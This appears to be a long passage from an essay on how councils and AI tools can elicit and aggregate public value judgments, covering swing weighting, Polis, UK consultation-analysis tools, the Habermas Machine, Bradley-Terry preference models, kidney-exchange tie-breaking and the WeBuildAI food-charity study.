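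Mann is also cautious about adding up the arguments. He would rely on the sum only where the arguments for a plan are benefits that can be added together and the arguments against it are drawbacks that can be subtracted. He adds that no discussion brings out every effect. The Government Analysis Function gives a more exact condition, mutual preferential independence, which means that how much of one effect a person would give up for another must not depend on the level of a third. Asked how many extra minutes on the bus she would accept to prevent one injury a year, Ana may reply that it depends on whether the shops stay open, because she has little reason to hurry to a street of closed shops. The Function treats "it depends" as a warning sign and suggests redefining the effects. The council could, for example, replace journey times and trade with a single effect, how easily people can reach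 the shops they use.

In a sum, enough small gains can also outweigh any loss. Some participants will reject this, and one might hold that no saving in bus time justifies removing a crossing that a blind neighbour relies on. The tool can let that person set a minimum that a plan must meet before its gains count. The minimum should apply only to that person's verdict, because applying it to everyone's would give one participant a veto.

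Some philosophers doubt that weighing reasons should involve numbers. *Wellman And Govier On Weighing Considerations In Conductive Pro And Contra Arguments* (2010) discusses Carl Wellman's view that people weigh reasons as they might heft two objects, by judging which is heavier, without units or an automatic procedure. Mann partly agrees, since he regards a number on his scale as shorthand for a phrase such as "somewhat plausible". The third decimal in Ben's score of −0.088 is therefore meaningless. It is more useful to know how easily his verdict would change. If he lowered the weight of trade from 0.7 to 0.6 and spread the difference over the other effects in proportion, his score would turn positive, so "close to undecided" describes him better than the exact score does.

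### Weighing the change that is actually at stake

Ben's form has questions about whether the shops will lose trade because of the lane and how important lost trade is, but not about how much trade they would lose. He may have pictured shops closing while Ana pictured a few missed sales. If so, they disagree about a forecast, but the form records it as a disagreement about values.

MCDA practitioners know this mistake well. The Government Analysis Function rejects weights that people base only on the names of the criteria. It gives the example of safety, which people may weight very highly because it sounds important, even if the best and worst options hardly differ in safety. Parnell and Trainor (2009) observe that a weight should reflect both an effect's importance and the range over which it varies, but that many analysts ask only about importance.

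The remedy is swing weighting. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, British guidance on appraising public spending, treats it as the critical element of the method. The tool shows the worst and best level of each effect across the options. Participants imagine every effect at its worst level and choose the one they would most like to move to its best. That change, or swing, gets 100 points. They rank the other swings and then rate them against it, and the tool divides each rating by the total to get the weights. Ranking comes first because people repeat their rankings much more reliably than their direct ratings.

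Suppose the forecasts for the bus lane are much milder than Ben feared.

| Effect | Swing from worst to best | Ben's points | New weight | Old weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries | From six a year to four | 100 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Trade | From a 2 per cent loss to no loss | 60 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Bus journeys | From 12 minutes to 8 | 40 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

With these weights and the same plausibility scores, Ben's proposal score is 0.324. He may still believe that thriving shops matter most on the street, but he has learned that the lane puts little of that at risk. If the forecast had been a 30 per cent loss, he might have kept his weight of 0.7. He should imagine each swing as certain, because the plausibility scores already account for doubt.

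In swing weighting, participants depend on whoever supplies the range. A council that wanted the lane could understate the loss of trade and so lower the weight that shopkeepers give it. Participants therefore need to be able to challenge the range as they would any other factual claim, and to revise their weights if it changes.

The starting number can also influence the weights people give. *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation* compared swing weighting, which starts from a high number, with SMART, which starts from a low one. University students used both methods to choose a mode of transport. Both showed anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to the first number they see, and SMART produced lower weights at the bottom of the scale. Swing weighting corrects for the size of an effect, but it doesn't reveal exact weights that people already had in mind.

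### Forty-five minutes on wastewater

A trained facilitator can explain the imaginary case and notice when someone has misunderstood it, but people who answer online do so without this help. Aubert, Esculier and Lienert (2020), in *Recommendations for online elicitation of swing weights from citizens in environmental decision-making*, asked 298 people in the Paris region to weigh objectives for future wastewater systems. Only 12 per cent, about 36 people, followed the swing procedure. Their weights differed from those of the people who had not followed it, and most respondents were unsure of their answers.

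Aubert, Schmid and Lienert (2023), in *Can online interfaces enhance learning for public decision-making?*, tried simpler instructions, a progress bar and warnings about inconsistent entries. Respondents in German-speaking Switzerland weighed ten objectives for choosing among six wastewater systems. Some weighed the objectives again using a second method, saw where the two sets of weights conflicted, and could revise them. These respondents did better on a test of facts about wastewater, but found the checks demanding and thought they had learned less. A version with a story, characters and music also improved test results, though its users felt less sure they understood the process.

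People invited to the Swiss survey were told that it would take at least 45 minutes and would not work on a phone. Of the 2,094 who started, 769 remained in the analysis after dropouts and data cleaning. They were representative of the Swiss population in age and gender, but quotas for age and gender can't correct for including only people willing to spend that long on a survey about wastewater. Participants also received a small reward, which few councils offer for answering a consultation.

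Mann's form would require more of participants. Each argument can need four plausibility scores and a weight, so forty arguments mean two hundred numbers, which participants may have to revisit in the next round. Meetings take even longer. *A decision evaluation tool* (2020) describes a procedure in which participants discuss the policies, suggest changes and agree on a list of criteria before they start ranking in the fourth session. That preparation probably improves the rankings, but it favours people who can attend four sessions, which a bus driver on shifts may be unable to do.

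Absence can leave arguments off the list and distort what the council infers from the scores as a whole, though Ana's score remains just as accurate a record of what she thinks. If nobody from the side streets takes part, their argument may never reach the form, and the other participants can't restore it by changing the weights. This can happen even when the process is open to everyone. Mann has since called for incentives to participate, and criticises majority voting because it systematically disregards minority concerns.

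British MCDA practice allows a smaller group to set the weights. Officials appoint these "decision stakeholders", while others advise. The Government Analysis Function often recommends limiting the weighting to people with a strategic view of the problem. This makes workshops manageable, but whoever appoints the group influences the result. Facilitators are also supposed to challenge views that arise from personal aspirations rather than the organisation's aims. Ben's worry about his own shop might count as such a view, although Rittel's model includes him because the plan affects him.

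MCDA practice also takes its estimates of the effects from measurements or experts, not from the people who give the weights. This feature is easier to combine with deferring. If the council supplied the factual scores, participants would have to enter only the deontic scores and the weights. The council would have to let them overrule an expert, because Ben knows when the delivery vans come and a consultant may not.

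The full procedure therefore suits a dispute with perhaps a dozen arguments and participants who will stay to the end, especially if the council pays people from the side streets to attend. The evidence on burden is a reason to shorten the form and recruit more carefully, but not to have a machine fill in the blanks, since the absent residents would still have no say.

### What the software has to do

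Some of the software exists. Eawag's *Software to elicit weights for Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, from the institute behind the wastewater surveys, offers swing weighting with an optional second method and a consistency check. A council can use it for an online survey or in a facilitated session. Mann's procedure also needs a record of the arguments behind the criteria, and in 2010 he knew of no argument-mapping program that analysed them in enough detail for scoring. A tool that does the whole job should meet these requirements:

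- It keeps the original wording of each contribution next to the condensed argument, and lets the contributor object to a paraphrase or a merger.
- When someone gives a factual claim a negative score, it asks whether they expect no effect or the opposite effect.
- It leaves deontic scores and weights empty until the participant enters them. An empty box is a missing answer, so the software must not convert it into a zero, which means "don't know", or into an equal share of the weight.
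- It shows the range of each effect and where the forecast came from, and invites participants to revise their weights when the range changes.
- It accepts "it depends" as an answer, and sends the explanation to the staff who maintain the list of effects.
- It keeps earlier entries, and publishes how many people started and finished, and which streets they came from.

Participants also need to see how their entries led to their result. Ben's page should list his three argument weights, show his verdict as narrowly against the lane, and show that it would reverse if he gave trade a weight below about 0.62. He can then keep or change his entries.

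## Helping large groups state their values without answering for them

Ben can check his result because he entered every number behind it. If five thousand people write to the council about the bus lane, there are too many letters to give each its own line on a form, so software has to condense them before anyone can weigh them. The council is still deferring to the public if the condensed version contains the value premises people stated, as strongly as they stated them. Software can condense views by grouping people according to their votes, sorting replies into themes, or drafting a statement for the group to endorse.

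### Grouping people by their votes

On Polis, an online platform, people write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. The software places people who voted alike close together on a map and groups them into clusters, so nobody has to declare a side. *Habermolt* (2026) describes Polis as bringing out the geometry of a disagreement instead of distilling one consensus statement.

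Polis finds statements that several clusters accept by multiplying together the share of people who agree in each cluster. Suppose the bus lane divides a thousand voters into a cluster of 700, mostly bus users, and a cluster of 300, mostly shopkeepers and their customers.

| Statement | Agree, cluster of 700 | Agree, cluster of 300 | Agree overall | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The council ought to create the lane this year" | 95% | 20% | 72.5% | 0.19 |
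| "Any lane ought to come with loading bays" | 65% | 70% | 66.5% | 0.46 |

The first statement ranks highest by a simple count, and the second ranks highest by the product. Multiplying gives the smaller cluster as much influence as the larger one. That is a value judgment about majorities, though a reasonable one if the council wants a plan that both sides can accept. The clustering also affects the result. Thirty side-street residents who vote like bus users on everything except the traffic outside their doors will probably be placed in the large cluster, where they make up only 4 per cent and their objections barely change the product.

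Polis leaves every statement in its author's words, so it is the least likely of these methods to distort them. But a vote on a premise doesn't record how much it matters to the voter, so Polis would show that Ana and Ben agree on every goal without showing why they disagree about the lane. Vague statements also do well, since "the street ought to work for everyone" could win support in every cluster without helping the council choose. Organisers can add statements with explicit trade-offs, such as "I would accept 2 per cent less trade for two fewer injuries a year", but then the organisers are choosing the trade-offs.

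### Sorting replies into themes

Most public consultations collect written replies. The UK's Department for Transport runs about 55 consultations a year and, with the Alan Turing Institute, built a language-model tool to analyse the replies. The department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes how it works. Several model runs read the replies in different random orders and propose themes, then a further step merges duplicates. Officials read a random sample of replies and edit the list of themes. The models then label each reply with the themes it mentions, and the tool keeps a label only if most runs agree on it. The tool also lists "golden insights", which are rare themes that may matter for policy.

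The department tested the tool in two ways. In the blind test, people and the tool analysed the same replies separately. In the live pilots, officials corrected the tool's output, and the department compared the original with the corrected version.

| | Blind test | Live pilots |
|---|---|---|
| People's main themes that the tool found | 75% | 90% |
| The tool's themes that matched one of theirs | 50% | 91% |
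| Labelling score (F₁, maximum 1) | 0.75 | 0.93 |

F₁ falls when the tool misses a label or adds a wrong one. The blind figures better reflect how the tool performs unaided, because reviewers who start from a plausible list tend to leave much of it unchanged. The department acknowledges this risk. Google supplied the models and advertises "up to 90% accuracy", which is closer to the pilot figures.

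In the blind test, the tool missed 41 of the 165 themes on the human list, and on the worst question it missed 43 per cent. Half of the tool's own themes matched nothing on that list. Some of those may be inventions and others real themes that people overlooked, but this test cannot be used to tell which are which. A language model did the matching, and it had an F₁ of about 0.8 in a separate test, so the 75 per cent of human themes counted as found is approximate.

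Human coders are an imperfect standard as well. On ten questions that several people coded, chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.52 among the people and 0.56 between them and the tool. But on one of these questions, two people agreed at 0.77 and the tool reached only 0.60. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports a similar result for Consult, another government tool. When 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses, Consult's labels agreed with the reviewers' more closely than the reviewers agreed with each other. DSIT, the UK's technology ministry, plans to use Consult on major consultations without officials reading every response, though they will still review the themes.

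An average score doesn't show whose views were left out. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on summaries of 3,000 opinions and found that they tended to under-represent minority stances. Off-the-shelf models' ratings of summaries also had only limited correlation with human ratings, so using a second model to check the first for fairness is a weak check. The Department for Transport found no systematic difference in labelling accuracy between demographic groups on three questions. That is mildly reassuring, but only 11 of the respondents were 70 or older, and the analysis did not cover the step in which the tool generates the themes.

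### How a summary can decide a value question

A summary can be accurate about most letters and still settle what the council ought to care about.

| What residents wrote | What the summary contains | What disappears |
|---|---|---|
| "You must not send cars past our children's doors" | "Concerns about side-street traffic" | The "ought": a demand has become a worry |
| "Ban cars from the street" and "Leave drivers alone" | "Views on car access" | Two opposite deontic premises |
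| Four letters about the crossing that a blind neighbour uses | Nothing | The premise and any weight it might have had |

The scores above don't measure the first kind of loss because they record only whether each label is present. A reply forbidding something and a reply expressing worry about it can both receive the correct label.

Merging themes depends on how general each theme should be, and some of the department's reviewers could not decide whether to keep one theme on accessible travel or a separate theme for each mode of transport. The same responses can look like a dominant view when grouped under one broad theme and like scattered complaints when split into five narrow ones. The department advises officials to report broad proportions instead of exact percentages. It also warns that a common theme need not matter more than a rare one, which a minister who receives a ranked list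 may forget.

Officials may also remove themes that they consider unimportant for policy. In the terms of Mann's form, this gives the point a weight of zero on behalf of everyone who raised it. Other themes are missed because reviewers read none of the replies that raise them. In one example, the department's calculator recommends reading 120 of 5,000 replies to be about 95 per cent confident of seeing all 15 main themes, provided that each occurs in at least 5 per cent of replies. Thirty letters from the side streets would make up only 0.6 per cent. A sample of 120 would have a 48 per cent chance of containing none of them, and a reviewer would have to read about 475 replies to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Golden insights might catch these letters, but the blind test did not score rare themes separately.

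The Planning Inspectorate, which handles planning appeals in England and examines national infrastructure projects, updated its guidance on AI on 23 September 2026. According to *AI In Planning Casework* (Haycock, 2026), local planning authorities and applicants who use AI to summarise representations or consultation responses must still provide the originals. Anyone who submits AI-assisted material should also state what the AI did, which passages it affected and what checks they made. The guidance is not legally binding. PEDW, the Welsh counterpart, also tells the public that AI summaries do not replace a full review of the documents.

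An inspector who has the original letters can discover that a summary turned a demand into a concern. But when there are five thousand letters, the summary will largely determine which ones the inspector opens. Each theme therefore needs a link to its letters, and the inspector needs a list of letters that match no theme. Haycock adds that AI has made it easy to send nearly the same letter many times. He notes that a hundred poor arguments are unlikely to carry much weight, while a single good one can affect a decision. This is another reason not to rank themes by the number of letters that raise them.

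### Drafting a statement for the group to endorse

The Habermas Machine goes further than sorting by writing the group's opinion. Google DeepMind built it on Chinchilla, a 2022 language model, and collected the data in 2023, so the model tested is now several generations old. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) named it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people reach agreement when they deliberate under ideal conditions.

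The system imitates a mediator who meets each party in private. About five people each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and then:

1. A language model drafts 16 candidate statements from the opinions.
2. A smaller model predicts how each participant would rank the candidates, given what that person wrote.
3. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats these steps to produce several winners.
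4. The participants rank those statements themselves, and the same rule picks one.
5. Each participant criticises the chosen statement in private. The system drafts revised statements from the opinions and critiques, and the participants rank again.
6. The participants choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The smaller model learned to predict rankings from those of earlier participants. It gives each statement a number r for each person, such that the probability of the person preferring statement a to statement b is

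P(a over b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)).

If Ana's numbers are 2 for one statement and 1 for another, the model gives a 73 per cent probability that she will prefer the first.

The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares the statements in pairs, and a statement that beats all the others wins. Its main advantage here is that near-duplicates do not split the vote. Suppose three of five people favour a lane with loading bays and the other two favour "No lane", but the model has drafted three versions of the lane statement and each of its three supporters puts a different one first. "No lane" then gets two first choices, and each lane version gets one. In paired comparisons, however, each lane version beats "No lane" by three to two. The example also shows that the rule follows majorities. A designer who cared most about the least satisfied person might have chosen another rule.

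The tool infers participants' values to a small extent when it predicts how they would rank statements. Otherwise, it leaves value judgments to them. Participants' votes can correct the predictions, but only among the statements that the model selected.

The study involved 5,734 UK adults, most recruited through an online platform. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers put 439 people into 75 groups and randomly chose one member of each group to mediate. Mediators could earn a bonus for statements that the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent. The machine's statements were longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. The machine's advantage was modest, the human mediators were amateurs, and neither had a critique round. Outside raters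 found the machine's statements clearer and better at capturing the majority's view, but no better at including the minority's.

The critique round helped. In three further cohorts, with 1,692 participants, people chose the revised statement over the first one 64 to 68 per cent of the time. They might have been rewarding their own effort, so the researchers had another 245 people write critiques and then rank statements that either used or ignored them. The statements that used the critiques ranked higher. People in the minority made up 29 per cent of their groups on average. By a measure of how closely texts match in position, their opinions carried 29 per cent of the weight in the first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones.

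Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the percentage-point gap between the two sides of a group, so a four-to-one split scores 60 points. The score rose by about 8 points on average, and in the first cohort the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Agreement did not change among 372 people who only read one another's opinions. The researchers repeated the procedure with a demographically representative sample of 200 people, who met online for three weekly sessions, and found a similar rise. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country grew from 39 to 51 per cent, while views on Brexit did not change.

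A council that wants to defer should be careful with such gains, because people may have learned from their neighbours or a well-written compromise may have swayed them. The researchers found no link between how often a group's statements leaned towards the majority and how far its opinions shifted that way, which counts against simple steering. They also saw similar convergence when the human mediator's statement won, so mediation itself may explain much of the effect. As on Polis, people who endorse the same statement can still disagree about the lane.

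Later critics questioned the aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises objections from 2025, including Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in discussion, and that Habermas did not make consensus the goal of deliberation. Palomo Hernández argued that the training data, the target and the aggregation rule all contain a view of what deliberation is for. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) defines common ground more modestly, as what participants accept for the purposes of a conversation even if they don't believe it deeply, and treats it as a step before negotiation or decision. That definition meets Volpe's objection if the council uses the statement to open a discussion, but not if it attaches the statement to its decision as the residents' conclusion.

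*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* notes that there is still relatively little empirical work on how well language models support deliberation. Who takes part may matter as much as what the model writes. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation that AI facilitated, especially if they were sceptical of AI. A council that used such a tool could therefore lose the sceptics' values before anyone drafted a statement. *Habermolt* identifies human attention as the remaining bottleneck, since people must still read, write and return, and delegates the deliberation to AI representatives. That saves participants time, but the model then answers for them instead of deferring to them.

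### Settling the criteria before the proposals

When people discuss criteria and plans together, someone who already wants a particular plan can look for criteria that favour it. *Argument schemes for two-phase democratic deliberation* (Bench-Capon, Prakken and Visser, 2011) proposes separating the two discussions. Citizens first take a list of social aims, mark some as essential, and argue about which measurable criteria show that a proposal serves each aim. Meeting a sufficient criterion guarantees that a proposal achieves the aim, while failing a necessary criterion means that it violates the aim. Citizens make proposals only after this first phase, and a proposal must achieve every essential aim to remain under consideration.

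The example question is how to reduce deaths on British roads. Participants sort the aims into levels of importance. Starting with the most important level, the method scores each proposal by the number of aims it achieves minus the number it violates. It moves down a level only to break a tie.

| Level | More speed cameras | More traffic police | Public education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top: safety, less public distress, respect for the law, police free for serious crime | 2 − 0 = 2 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
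| Middle: privacy | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Low: personal freedom, controlled spending | Already out | 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

More police and public education tie. If money is short and participants move controlled spending to the top level, cameras win 3 to 2 to 1.

The example also shows why the order of the discussions matters. Most participants would measure respect for the law by the number of speeding offences. Libertarians reply that people will respect the law only when it stops imposing speed limits. If the group postpones this dispute until the proposals are known, supporters of public education have a reason to side with the libertarians, because the libertarian criterion would make their own proposal the clear winner. Voting on the criterion in the first phase, before the proposals are known, removes that incentive.

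Bench-Capon and colleagues presented a theoretical model and wrote that testing its practical benefits would require a trial with real users. They also assumed that participants argue for the common good. Because the method counts aims, the way a summary condenses them can change the result. If a summary split "police free for serious crime" into one aim about burglary and another about assault, more police and public education would each drop to 1 at the top level, and cameras would win.

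A council can't fully separate collecting values from presenting proposals. People on the side streets may realise what they stand to lose only when they see a map of the proposed lane, so they need a way to add criteria later, with a public record of who added each one and when. Residents also can't weight the criteria until they see the proposals, because swing weighting requires the range of each effect. A council could draft the criteria from the first round of letters, let residents amend them, publish the proposals, and then ask for weights.

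### Checks for whoever commissions the tool

A commissioner can run most of these checks on a few hundred contributions before signing a contract, and should repeat them on the live consultation.

- **Code a sample blind.** Two people identify the themes before they see the tool's output. Report how many of their themes the tool found, and how often the two people agreed with each other.
- **Plant rare concerns.** Add a few invented letters to a test copy, each with a distinctive "ought", and count how many survive into the final summary.
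- **Size the sample for the smallest group that matters.** If thirty side-street letters among five thousand must not go unseen, 120 letters are too few.
- **Compare the force of the wording.** Mark each sampled letter as a forecast, a wish or a demand, and check whether a reader of the summary would mark it the same way.
- **Run it again.** Shuffle the letters, or change the number of clusters, and see which themes or shared statements disappear.
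- **Ask the contributors.** Show people the theme or statement that is supposed to cover their view and let them reject it. Publish the rejection rate for small groups separately, because a high average can hide them.
- **Find out what participants knew.** The sample documentation for the Habermas Machine in *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) states that the system does not inform participants, so someone else has to supply the traffic forecasts before the discussion begins.
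- **Keep the trail.** Publish the originals, with personal details removed, link every theme to its letters, and list each theme that an official dropped or merged, with the official's reason.

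## Learning value premises from recorded human judgments

Forms, workshops and consultations depend on people answering when the council asks. A council that handles hundreds of small applications a year can't ask the public to weigh the effects of each one. But it has records of its earlier decisions, and it could collect a few thousand quick choices from residents and reuse them. A tool can derive its deontic premises or weights from records like these.

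### Five choices on the way to a weight

Whoever builds such a tool has to choose:

1. **Which record to use.** Past decisions concern real plans, but they mix what officials valued with what the law, the budget and the deadline allowed. Fresh choices between invented cases can isolate a single comparison, but nobody has to live with the result.
2. **Whose judgments count.** A record of council votes leaves out everyone who isn't a councillor. A paid online panel includes whoever signs up.
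3. **How to fit a model.** The builder assumes some rule by which values produce choices, then looks for the numbers that make the rule reproduce the record as closely as possible.
4. **How to turn the result into premises or weights.** A fitted number may only describe how often people chose something. The tool then has to treat it as a statement about how much that thing matters.
5. **Where to use the result.** The tool might rank every plan, or only separate plans that are otherwise tied.

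For the bus lane, a council might take its votes on forty earlier street schemes, count all councillors equally, and look for the weights on injuries, journey times and trade that best reproduce the votes. Votes on forty schemes aren't enough to estimate many weights precisely. And if every scheme that reduced the shops' trade also prevented injuries, the votes can't show how much the council cared about either one.

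### Why a council might want this

One reason to train a planning tool on past decisions is to make future ones more consistent. In an essay for The Journal, an Irish news site, the architect Garry Miley argues that Ireland's planning system leaves too much to the judgment of individual officials, so its decisions are inconsistent and the public lacks confidence in it. He proposes giving an AI model the relevant laws, guidelines and development plans, and training it on previous decisions to distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. Officials would still make the final decision and judge questions of taste, such as the design of a new entrance to the St Stephen's Green shopping centre in Dublin.

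This is one architect's opinion, and he offers no trial results, but part of the argument is sound. If one official in ten refuses every roof terrace, a model fitted to all ten officials' decisions will mostly treat terraces as the other nine do. Decisions would no longer depend on which official reviewed the drawings. But the model would reproduce any habit that most of the officials share.

The planning files Miley has in mind also show only whether officials allowed a building, and seldom whether the neighbours were glad of it ten years later. A refused building has no outcome to record. A model trained on these files would learn what officials tend to permit, so somebody would have to add evidence about how the permitted buildings turned out. Some of the consistency he hopes for doesn't require a trained model. He suggests replacing the rule that "building heights respond to their surroundings"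 with a limit of seven storeys, and a council can enact that limit without consulting past decisions.

Deriving value premises from recorded judgments also scales well, because weights that took a month to collect take almost no work to reuse on the next application. It can also give some voice to people who can no longer state their views. The clearest case is advance care planning in medicine, where people say which treatments they would want if they became unable to decide.

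Sim, Foong and colleagues (2026), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, had 15 people aged 40 or over in Singapore train an AI agent to decide for them. Six of the 15 could not name anyone they trusted to do this. Participants first entered what they valued in daily life, their goals for medical care, and how much pain and expense they would accept to live longer. They then went through five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with the family in disagreement. In each, they decided whether they would want resuscitation if their heart stopped before seeing the agent's recommendation and reasons. The agent was the language model GPT-4o, prompted with each person's entries and latest answers.

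Participants' first choices matched the agent's recommendation in 56 of 75 decisions (75 per cent). After reading the agent's reasons, they changed their minds and agreed with it in nine more, which raised agreement to 65 decisions (87 per cent). The initial figure is more relevant because an unconscious patient can't be persuaded by the agent's reasons.

In the study's table of decisions, a rule that gave everyone the most common answer to each scenario would have matched 53 of the 75 first choices. The rule depends on already knowing those answers, and 15 people is a small sample, but the result suggests that the personal record added little to what the scenario alone would predict. Human proxies such as relatives also make mistakes, misrepresenting patients' wishes about a third of the time in research cited by Sim and colleagues. That research used different cases, so the figures don't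 show which is the better proxy.

Nine of the 15 participants also changed at least one stated preference between scenarios. If preferences can change within a single session, a record from five years ago may no longer match a person's views.

In planning, the people who cannot be asked include the future residents of a street. Unlike the patients, they have left no record of their judgments. A tool meant to represent their values has to use other people's judgments, so the argument from care planning only partly applies.

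### Turning choices into strengths

Many systems of this kind rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which converts choices between pairs into a number for each item, called its strength. The model assumes that the odds of preferring one item to another equal the ratio of their strengths:

P(i over j) / P(j over i) = s_i / s_j

or, equivalently,

P(i over j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j).

The Habermas Machine's ranking model has the same form, with e^r as the strength.

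Suppose the council asks a panel of residents to choose between improvements to the shopping street. In 75 of 100 choices, the panel prefers two fewer injuries a year to a bus journey four minutes shorter. The odds are 75 to 25, so injuries have three times the strength of bus time. In 60 of 100 choices, the panel prefers the shorter journey to avoiding a 2 per cent loss of trade. The odds are 60 to 40, so bus time has 1.5 times the strength of trade. Only ratios matter, so the analyst can set trade to 1. Bus time is then 1.5 and injuries are 3 × 1.5 = 4.5. Dividing each strength by their total, 7, gives the weights, which must sum to 1.

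| Improvement | Strength | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Two fewer injuries a year | 4.5 | 0.643 |
| Bus journey four minutes shorter | 1.5 | 0.214 |
| No loss of trade, instead of 2 per cent | 1 | 0.143 |

The panel has not yet compared injuries with trade, but the model predicts that it would put injuries first in 4.5/5.5 of its choices, or about 82 per cent. If the panel does so in 80 of 100 choices, the model fits well. If it does so in only 60, no set of strengths can reproduce all three results, and the panel may be weighing something that the model leaves out.

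### What it takes to read a strength as a weight

The last step in that calculation, dividing by 7, assumes that how often people choose something shows how much it matters to them. Suppose all 100 residents cared slightly more about the injuries than about the bus journey. They would choose injuries every time, the ratio of strengths would have no upper limit, and the weight of bus time would shrink to zero, even though they all care about it almost as much. A strength measures how predictable a choice is, so near-unanimous choices can give the same strengths whether the difference in how much people care is small or large.

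In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) report a survey in which one type of patient had more than four times the strength of the next. They warn that this doesn't make saving the first patient four times as important. They expect a proper weight to rise with strength, but not necessarily in proportion to it.

The difference can change whether a plan is favoured. Taking the square root of each strength keeps the order of the three improvements but moves the weights closer together, to 0.488, 0.282 and 0.230. Suppose the council is also considering wider pavements, and the arguments have a plausibility of 0.6 for fewer injuries, −0.7 for slower buses and −0.6 for lost trade. The pavements score 0.15 with the weights in the table but −0.04 with the square roots, and the panel's choices don't show which set of weights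 is right.

Pooling the judgments is a further assumption, since a panel of bus passengers and shopkeepers can produce weights that none of its members holds. The model supplies only the weights. The questions given to the panel already contained the deontic premises that injuries ought to fall and that the shops ought to keep their trade.

An analyst can rely less on strengths by varying the amounts. If the panel splits evenly between two fewer injuries and six minutes off the bus journey, its middle member values them equally. If each minute also counts equally, preventing the two injuries should get one and a half times the weight of the four-minute saving, rather than the three times calculated from the strengths. This takes more questions, but the answers concern how much people would give up, which is what a weight should express.

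### Breaking ties between kidney patients

In a kidney exchange, patients swap donors when their own willing donors are medically incompatible with them. An algorithm searches for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. Several sets often tie, and the software picks one for reasons unrelated to the patients. Freedman and colleagues asked whether the software could use recorded human judgments to break these ties instead.

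They first asked 100 people, recruited online in 2016 and 2017, to name patient features that an allocation policy morally ought to consider and features that it ought not to. Age came up 80 times as something to consider, health-related behaviour 53 times and general health 44 times. Having dependents came fourth, with 18 mentions, and the researchers dropped it and everything below it. They acknowledge that their instructions had mentioned age as an example.

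A second group of 289 people then compared invented patients who were 30 or 70 years old, had drunk rarely or heavily before their diagnosis, and either had skin cancer in remission or no other major illness. Each person judged all 28 pairs of the eight possible patients. This took seven minutes on average, whereas the Swiss wastewater survey asked people for at least 45 minutes. The 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other major illness was chosen in 94 per cent of comparisons, and the 70-year-old who drank heavily and had skin cancer in remission was chosen in 6 per cent. The researchers fitted the Bradley-Terry model to all 8,092 choices.

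They then used the strengths only to break ties. The algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, ignoring personal characteristics. It then searches the solutions that reach this number for the one whose patients have the highest total strength. The researchers chose this limit because they had not asked survey participants whether two patients of one type should come before three of another.

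In simulations of five years of matching, the algorithm found kidneys for about 62 per cent of patients with or without the strengths. But with them, the most favoured type of patient received a kidney nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Almost all of the change was among pairs with hard-to-match blood types, so for these patients a rule that only breaks ties has a large effect on whether they get a kidney.

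The researchers also replaced the strengths with nearly equal numbers, from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order. The results barely changed, so the worry about reading strengths as weights hardly matters in this setting, where the results depend almost entirely on the order. But when a planning tool adds up several weighted arguments, the sizes of the numbers can change the result, as the example of the wider pavements shows.

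Freedman and colleagues did not recommend using their numbers in a real exchange. They wanted patients, donors, surgeons and policy-makers to take part, and they wanted people to learn the prognosis before judging a patient with cancer in remission. Later research examined the disagreements that a single set of strengths conceals. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) analyzed survey data from the same group at Duke University, using a model from economics that lets preferences vary from person to person. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) continued this work.

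### A model for each person at a food charity

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food from shops and canteens, and volunteers drive it to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Staff dispatchers decided who got each delivery, sometimes more than a hundred a day. Without intending to, they were sending 70 per cent of the donations to a fifth of the organisations, because they tended to pick whichever organisation was convenient or came to mind.

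If the charity had trained a model on its own past decisions, as Miley proposes for Irish planning, the model would have learned this habit too. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) created a new record instead. Over a year, they worked with 23 participants from among staff, volunteers, donors and recipient organisations, 15 of whom completed every individual session.

Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation, given facts such as the travel time, the poverty rate in the area and the date of the last delivery. A program used the answers to fit a separate set of weights for each person. Participants also wrote their own scoring rules, giving points for each factor. They then saw the two models as graphs, along with the cases where the models disagreed, and chose the one that represented them better.

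Ten of the 15 participants chose the fitted model and five chose their own written rules. Among the 14 people with complete results, the fitted models predicted an average of 83 per cent of new answers and the written rules predicted 78 per cent. But one participant, who worked for a shelter and food pantry, chose his own rules, which predicted 76 per cent of his answers, over a fitted model that predicted 90 per cent. He thought a policy should come from principles, and he did not trust his case-by-case answers. A tool that selected models by accuracy alone would have used the fitted model instead of his rules.

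People also expressed different values depending on how they were asked. One member of staff gave more importance to poverty and income when she wrote rules, and to travel time when she compared cases, because the cases reminded her of her daily work. She chose the fitted model as more realistic, though someone else with the same two results could reasonably have chosen the written rules. A volunteer noticed that he had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided that size should not matter. A model fitted to his first answers would have encoded this inconsistency as a preference.

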